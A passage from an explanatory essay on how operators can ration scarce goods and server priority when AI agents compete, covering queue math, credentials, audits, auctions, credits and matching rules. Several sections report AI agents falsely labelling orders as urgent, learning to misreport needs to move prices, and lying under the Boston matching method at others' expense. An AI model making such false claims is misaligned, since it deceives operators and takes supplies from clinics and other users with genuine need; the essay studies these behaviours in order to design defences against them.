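for a lot of 50 ether. Any keeper with enough Dai could have paid that and still made a large profit with an honest bid. A likely reason so few did is that their software offered fees suited to a normal day and failed to raise them in time. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* says the congestion and the fall in prices caught keepers off guard.

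ConsenSys, which builds software for Ethereum, concluded that the network's incentives had worked, because people who paid more were served first and fees soon fell. That is a fair description, but a fee reflects only what the sender offers, so a price update that protected thousands of borrowers waited behind anyone who paid more to sell their own ether. Ethereum did not list critical transactions or reserve space for them.

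MakerDAO could have reserved Dai for its own emergency bids or refused to sell below a minimum price. Longer auctions would also have given delayed bids time to arrive. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) reports that MakerDAO's community later fixed most of the problems behind the incident, but that the redesigned auctions still needed testing.

### Agents that shop

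Software now bids for ordinary goods too. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Suppose a storm is coming and a shop has 500 generators. Sixty clinics need one each, and 5,000 households have told their agents to buy one. The table shows how many clinics get a generator if the shop chooses at random among orders of equal rank.

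| How the shop handles the orders | Clinics served, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No priority | About 6 |
| Ten-minute pause, then no priority | About 6 |
| Top rating for clinics only | 60 |
| Top rating for clinics and 2,000 agents | About 15 |
| 60 generators set aside for clinics | 60 |

In the fourth row, 2,060 buyers share the top rating, so each has a 24% chance. If marking an order as urgent is free, an agent has good reason to do it, and its owner may even believe the order is urgent. Adding a higher rating for the clinics would help only until other agents started using it too.

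Setting generators aside avoids this as long as agents cannot draw on the clinics' share. A health authority could give each clinic a claim on one generator. The claim would expire after the storm, much as wartime agencies received metal for one quarter. If the authority tried to issue 2,000 claims, it would notice that only 60 generators were available. Shortly before the storm, any generators that clinics had not claimed could go to households.

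The pause doesn't help the clinics, but it can limit damage. An agent that receives no confirmation may order repeatedly, and a pause gives the shop time to find the duplicates before it ships anything. The company that runs the agents could do better by checking orders as a broker does, with limits on price, quantity and repeat purchases. A limit on its agents' combined orders would also catch a fault that makes each agent buy one unwanted generator. Shops would still need their own limits for agents that people run themselves.

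A pause can also cause a rush if agents can predict it. If the shop announces that sales will stop when 100 generators are left, agents that watch the stock have a reason to buy early, even for owners who are still undecided. The shop could instead collect all orders for ten minutes and then allocate the generators together, much as an exchange gathers orders before it reopens a share. An agent that orders in the first second would then have no advantage over a clinic manager who needs five minutes to fill in the form. The shop should not sell to the highest bidders at the end, since that would rank buyers by what they can pay, as Ethereum did.

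## Stopping false claims of priority

In the generator example, 2,000 agents that marked their orders as urgent cut the clinics' supply from 60 generators to about 15. False priority claims slow critical users in a queue in the same way. Take the earlier server, which can complete 10 requests a minute, receives 1 critical request a minute and uses preemption, and suppose that agents now send 17 requests a minute. If a share f of those requests falsely carry the critical label, the top class receives 1 + 17f requests a minute. A real critical request then takes an average of

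1/(10 − 1 − 17f) minutes

| Agents' requests with a false label | Mean time for a critical request | Honest agents' requests that the server reaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 s | 53% |
| 10% | 8.2 s | 48% |
| 25% | 12.6 s | 37% |
| 50% | 120 s | 6% |
| More than about 53% | grows without limit | None |

A few false claims do little harm, but each one gives the remaining agents more reason to lie, as the last column shows. When half the agents lie, an honest agent's request has a 6% chance of ever reaching the server, while a false claim gets there in two minutes. Lying may therefore spread, so an operator should act while few agents do it. The operator can check claims, punish false ones, charge for priority or ration it.

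### Checking who is asking

To check a claim, an operator has to know who made it. For an AI agent, that takes a credential that leads back to a person or company who can answer for the agent's actions. Many websites still go by the name that a bot gives itself, which any program can copy. Signed web requests are harder to fake. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, published a general method for them in 2024 and began adapting it to bots and agents in 2025. It works in three steps:

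1. The company that runs the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. For each request, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the destination and an expiry time.
3. The server that receives the request checks the signature against the published key.

A program that uses the company's name but lacks its secret key fails the check. The server can store the published keys in advance, so the check still works if the company's website is down.

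One company may run agents for millions of people, and its signature does not distinguish one agent from another. Under proposals for agent identifiers, each running agent would have its own number, linked to a record of who deployed it and whom to contact. An operator could then limit one misbehaving agent instead of blocking all the company's traffic. To protect privacy, the issuer could give each service a different number for the same person, so that services could not combine their records.

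Checks can be useful without catching every false claim. If half of the agents' requests are falsely labelled critical but the server catches nine in ten of these, critical requests take 7.4 seconds instead of 120. Wrongly rejecting real claims does more damage. One critical request a minute makes 1,440 a day, so wrongly rejecting 2% of them would send about 29 a day to the ordinary queue, which in this example never clears. Anyone whose claim is rejected therefore needs a quick way to reach a person.

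A signature or identifier cannot establish that a request is urgent. A hospital's agent may hold a valid credential and still mark an order for printer paper as critical, much as wartime contractors overused genuine ratings. The credential may also remain in place after the reason for it has ended, as it did for the technician in FirstNet's eligibility audit.

Operators can reduce overclaiming by tying priority to an event as well as to a user. An emergency dispatch centre could issue a code for each call it assigns, and the ambulance would send that code with its request for a green light. The code would expire when the job ends, so a crew on its lunch break would have no valid code. This works where somebody other than the claimant records the emergency. There may be no such record when a patient's own agent asks for an early appointment.

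### Audits and penalties

If an operator can't check every claim beforehand, it can investigate a sample afterwards and punish the false ones. A false claim then fails to pay if

audit probability × penalty > gain from the claim

Suppose a false claim of priority is worth $2 to an agent's owner and the operator audits 1% of claims. To deter false claims, the penalty has to exceed $2/0.01 = $200. If the operator can collect only a $50 deposit, it has to audit more than 4% of claims.

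In the shortage before a storm, however, a place near the front of the queue might be worth $50 instead of $2, and the penalty at the same audit rate would have to exceed $5,000. Penalties based on an ordinary day would be too small when the queue matters most. The operator could raise the audit rate during overloads, but its staff would probably be busy then. It could avoid that problem by keeping good records and auditing them a week later.

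Agents' persistence makes them easier to catch. A person who lies once faces a 1% chance of an audit, but an agent that makes 1,000 false claims is almost certain to be audited at least once. If the operator cancels the agent's credential the first time it finds a false claim, the agent will have made 100 false claims on average, for a total gain of $200. Cancellation therefore deters the owner only if the credential is worth more than $200 and is hard to replace.

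The penalty for a false claim has to reach somebody who can change how the agent behaves. A fine won't change an agent's behaviour unless its instructions take costs into account, but the company that built the agent can correct a fault in every copy. Owners might need a warning for a first offence before they are fined, because they may not know what their agent claimed.

Auditors also make mistakes. A hospital that makes 10,000 genuine claims a year would face about 100 audits at a rate of 1%. If auditors wrongly reject 5% of the claims they audit, the hospital pays five penalties, or $1,000 a year, and its managers may tell staff to claim priority less often. Heavy penalties can discourage the people the system is meant to serve, so auditors should reserve them for repeated or deliberate false claims.

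### Bidding for a place

Charging a price can discourage exaggerated claims without anyone having to investigate them. In the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey described in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose three agents want the next slot on a server, which is worth $30 to A, $26 to B and $12 to C. If they all bid what the slot is worth to them, A wins, pays B's bid of $26 and comes out $4 ahead. Any other bid above $26 would give A the same result, and a bid below $26 would lose the slot. B could win only by bidding more than $30, and would pay A's bid of $30 for a slot worth $26 to it. So nobody gains by overstating or understating the slot's value.

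Language models do not always recognize this. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had older models bid in groups of three for items worth up to $49 to each bidder. The models also bid in an auction with the same rules for winning and paying, but where the price rose in small steps and each bidder only had to choose whether to stay in.

| Model | Average bid compared with true value, sealed bids | Rising price |
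|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 too low | $0.10 too low |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 too low | $1.20 too low |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 too low | $0.50 too low |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 too low | $0.30 too low |

People in such experiments usually bid too much. Bidding too little also sends the slot to the wrong user. If A made Gemma's average error, it would bid $24.70 and lose to B, who needs the slot less.

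The rising price helps because each choice is easy to get right. While the price is below an item's value, a bidder can't lose anything by staying in and can only miss a possible gain by leaving. Prompts that laid out what would happen in each case roughly halved the errors, but prompts that told models to think about their opponents made them play worse overall. In an additional test, more capable models already bid close to the true value, so the auction format matters mainly for operators that expect cheap or old agents.

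In repeated auctions, an agent can also use today's bid to influence tomorrow's price. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, studied a planner that allocates one resource per round and must stay within a long-term budget, such as a limit on energy. A standard method raises or lowers an internal price after every round, depending on how much of the budget the last allocation used. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, agents learned by trial and error that they could move this price by misreporting their needs.

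Dai and colleagues restored nearly truthful reports with three changes. Winners make a payment based on the same principle as Vickrey's. The internal price stays fixed for a block of rounds, so a false report doesn't immediately affect it. Some rounds, chosen at random, leave agents worse off if they lie. Dai and colleagues proved that, for agents that care about money and value early gains more than late ones, the total loss compared with a planner who knows everything grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round therefore falls to about a tenth.

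A posted price list is simpler than an auction. Customers choose between, say, a cheap slow service and an expensive fast one, and the operator learns from their choice how urgent their job is. Elmachtoub and colleagues worked out what such a list can achieve on a server for AI jobs, where the operator also decides how much computing time each job gets. With only two kinds of customer, urgent and patient, a fully informed operator would sometimes do best by giving a large patient majority short jobs and serving them first. No price list can achieve this, because urgent customers would choose the faster option.

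The value lost this way depends on what extra computing time is worth. If a job's value rises in proportion to the time spent on it, the best list achieves at least 75% of the value the informed operator could. In simulations based on coding tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the loss reached 53%. The conflict disappears when customers vary smoothly in urgency and the operator can tailor the computing time to each, since the best plan then serves more urgent customers sooner.

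### Why ambulances should not bid

Santos, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies*, examined an auction for road junctions without traffic lights. Each driverless car bids to use specific patches of road at the exact times it needs to cross them. Winners pay what they bid, and losers try again in the next round.

In simulations of a single junction, cars that paid more waited less, but the average wait was longer than under first come, first served, and the gap grew with traffic. The system served the highest bidders instead of fitting in as many cars as possible. Even a driver with unlimited money could not avoid all delay, because poorer drivers were in front. An ambulance in the same lane would also get stuck behind them.

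A further rule sets a minimum price at each junction and raises it when too many cars want to cross:

new price = old price × (1 + excess cars/capacity)

If a road can take 20 cars and 30 want to use it, the price rises by half, from €1 to €1.50. Ten such increases in a row would take it from €1 to about €58. The rule spreads traffic across the city, and in a simulation modelled on Madrid's main roads, it gave drivers shorter trips on average than first come, first served. But the rule sets no upper limit on the price, and in heavy traffic with few other routes, prices could climb at every junction in the area.

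Santos and colleagues argue that emergency vehicles must cross first and free of charge. They also call for a price cap and a way to cross without paying when there is no free alternative route. They base these demands largely on Spanish law, which treats roads as public property and protects freedom of movement.

There are also economic reasons not to make ambulances bid for priority. An auction is useful when nobody else knows how much each bidder needs something, but a dispatch centre already knows that the ambulance is carrying somebody with a heart attack. The patient takes no part in the bidding, so the bid would depend on the ambulance service's budget. A service that can spend €40 on a trip would lose to a traveller who will pay €300 to catch a flight.

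A government could promise to cover any bid an ambulance makes. The ambulance would always win, but health money would pay for road space the same government could have given it for free. An unlimited account would also attract theft and misuse. The best argument for charging is that it discourages services from using sirens for routine transfers. Audits of siren use could do that without charging for each junction while a patient waits.

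### Credits instead of money

Credits can ration priority among non-emergency users without favouring the rich. In systems that researchers call "karma", every user gets the same allowance of credits, spends them to go first and cannot buy or sell them. A user who claims urgency today therefore has fewer credits for later.

Suppose an agent receives four credits a month and must spend one each time it goes first. Going first is worth $10 to its owner on four days a month and $1 on the others. If the agent claims priority on a $1 day, it gains $1 but gives up $10 later, so it has a reason to wait, and nobody needs to investigate whether its claim is true.

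This reasoning doesn't hold for an agent that won't need its credits later. A program that runs for only one task will spend everything it has, and an owner who can create new identities will never run out. So credits should belong to verified people or companies, however many agents they run. If unused credits all expire at the end of the month, agents have a reason to spend them in the last few days, which would cause a surge in demand. Staggered expiry dates would spread out that demand.

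Equal allowances also ignore differences in need. Someone with a chronic illness may have ten urgent days a month while their neighbour has none. Credits show only how urgent a request is compared with the same user's needs on other days, so one person may spend as many credits on their most urgent errand as another spends on a medical appointment. According to Dai and colleagues, methods that avoid money usually rely on stronger assumptions. The planner may have to know in advance how needs vary, fix each agent's fair share or be able to verify some claims.

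Limiting the number of credits does not stop agents from using many of them at once. In the queue above, the operator might issue enough credits for an average of 1.7 priority requests a minute, or 2,448 a day. If agents spread these requests evenly, the mean time for critical requests would stay at 8.2 seconds. If they use the whole day's credits within four hours, they send 10.2 priority requests a minute, which is more than the server can complete. Requests made with credits should therefore rank below those of verified critical users, whose mean time would then stay at 6.7 seconds no matter when agents use their credits.

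### A lottery for borderline claims

Some resources, such as subsidised housing and research grants, go to whoever makes the best case. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, studied how a planner should choose among claimants who can exaggerate how deserving they are, when greater exaggeration takes more effort. The planner wants to pick deserving claimants but also to limit the effort wasted on exaggerating.

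In one example, two claimants compete for one place. Each has a true merit between 0 and 1, and high merit is more common than low, so a claimant with merit m beats the other with probability m² if both are honest. Exaggerating by 0.1 costs a tenth of what the place is worth. If the other claimant is honest, this is not worthwhile for someone with merit 0.2, whose chance rises only from 4% to 9%, but it is for someone with merit 0.8, whose chance rises from 64% to 81%.

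The best policy for this case ranks weak claimants strictly, since they have no reason to exaggerate. If both claimants are in the middle, it holds a lottery that gives the better one higher odds, but limits the advantage so that the gain from exaggerating only offsets the effort. It also ranks strong claimants strictly, even though they exaggerate. They waste less effort than before because they no longer have to outdo exaggerated claims from the middle.

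Li and Qiu also prove that a lottery that reduces exaggeration without ending it is never the best option. It gives some places to the wrong people, and the remaining exaggeration still causes waste. In large programmes with many places, the lottery should cover claimants just above and below the cutoff, where a small exaggeration would otherwise decide the result.

Language models can make exaggeration easier, which makes a strict ranking more wasteful in Li and Qiu's model. The table applies their formulas to a claimant with the highest possible merit, who is certain to win but has to stay ahead of inflated claims from those with less merit.

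| Cost of exaggerating by 0.1, as a share of the place's value | Share of the place's value that the strongest claimant spends on exaggerating |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | Nothing |

When exaggerating costs 0.5%, everybody exaggerates so much more that the strongest claimant spends most of the place's value keeping up with the others. At 20%, no one gains by exaggerating, so claims are honest and the planner can rank them all accurately. Audits and penalties can raise this cost, which makes the ranking more accurate as well as punishing those who lie.

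A lottery suits claims of similar merit, such as those of two families who have waited about equally long for a flat. A lottery between an ambulance and a delivery van would be indefensible, since a dispatch record can settle which should go first.

### Rules that reward a lie

The allocation rule can make lying worthwhile. Suppose agents A, B and C each want a slot on a hospital scanner. A and B both prefer 9:00, and A has the stronger claim to it. C prefers 10:00, but B has a stronger claim to that slot than C.

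The "Boston" method, named after the city's old system for assigning school places, makes first-choice assignments final before considering anyone's second choice. If B truthfully asks for 9:00, A gets it, C gets 10:00, and B is left with 11:00. B could get 10:00 instead of C by pretending to prefer it. Deferred acceptance assigns each time provisionally to the best claim so far, so B can ask for 9:00, lose to A, and then take 10:00 from C without lying.

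*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on such methods. Five agents, who knew everyone's preferences, each submitted a ranking of five jobs or school places. Under the Boston method, many agents lied about their preferences, and those who did often got a place they liked better, at the expense of others.

The agents handled a more complicated method, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, poorly. This method identifies applicants who temporarily held a place, kept someone else out and then lost it. It cancels their claim to that place and runs the process again. Lying can sometimes help under this method, but the agents' lies often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or tried to be too clever.

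| Method | Truthful rankings, AI agents | Truthful rankings, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | 87% | about 70% |
| Choosing in random order | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The last row is only a rough comparison because the instructions differed, but agents told the truth more often than people under all three methods, and most often where lying could not help them. A method under which truth-telling is best therefore gives an operator useful protection, provided the agents can recognise that it is best. Gemini's agents often misreported under a method based on trading places in a circle, although telling the truth would have served them at least as well. GPT's agents were less truthful when the same problem was worded around jobs rather than schools.

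These methods protect against lies about what an agent prefers, but the operator still has to know how strong each claim is. If B could invent a medical emergency to get the stronger claim to 10:00, deferred acceptance would reward B just as if the emergency were real.

### Restraint built into the agent

Developers can also train agents not to make false claims. In September 2026 Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the code in training. It intends the code to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns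 mount*, 2026).

An agent that followed this rule would tell its owner that the queue is full instead of labelling the request critical. In the gym case, it would have left the waiting list alone. The rule takes effect before a request reaches any server, and it can cover loopholes that operators haven't thought to close. It also leaves less for the other remedies to do. If training cuts the share of false labels from 50% to 10%, the critical user's mean time falls from 120 seconds to 8.2, and auditors have far fewer false claims to find.

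Agents' own restraint cannot replace outside enforcement, because the operator of a shared resource does not choose which agents request it. Microsoft's code would apply only to Microsoft's models, and the next request may come from another company's model or one its owner has altered. If an honest agent keeps losing to false claims, its owner has a reason to switch to one that lies, unless checks and penalties make lying unprofitable.

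An honest agent can also pass on a lie. If its owner writes that a routine appointment is an emergency, the agent may have no way to tell that this is false, and it breaks no rule by repeating the claim. Only someone with access to the medical record could check it.

An operator also cannot judge an agent's restraint from the reasons it gives. In the auction experiments, Zhu and colleagues scored the short plans that models wrote before bidding. Prompts that improved the bids did not produce matching improvements in the plans, and other prompts changed the plans without improving the bids. To learn whether an agent claims priority honestly, a developer should therefore count its false claims in realistic tests, including some in which a lie would succeed.

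Failing a task can be dangerous in a real emergency. Suppose a clinic's credential expires overnight and its agent needs to order oxygen. The agent should alert a person at once rather than use another clinic's credential or quietly give up. The supplier needs somebody on duty who can confirm the emergency and approve the order.
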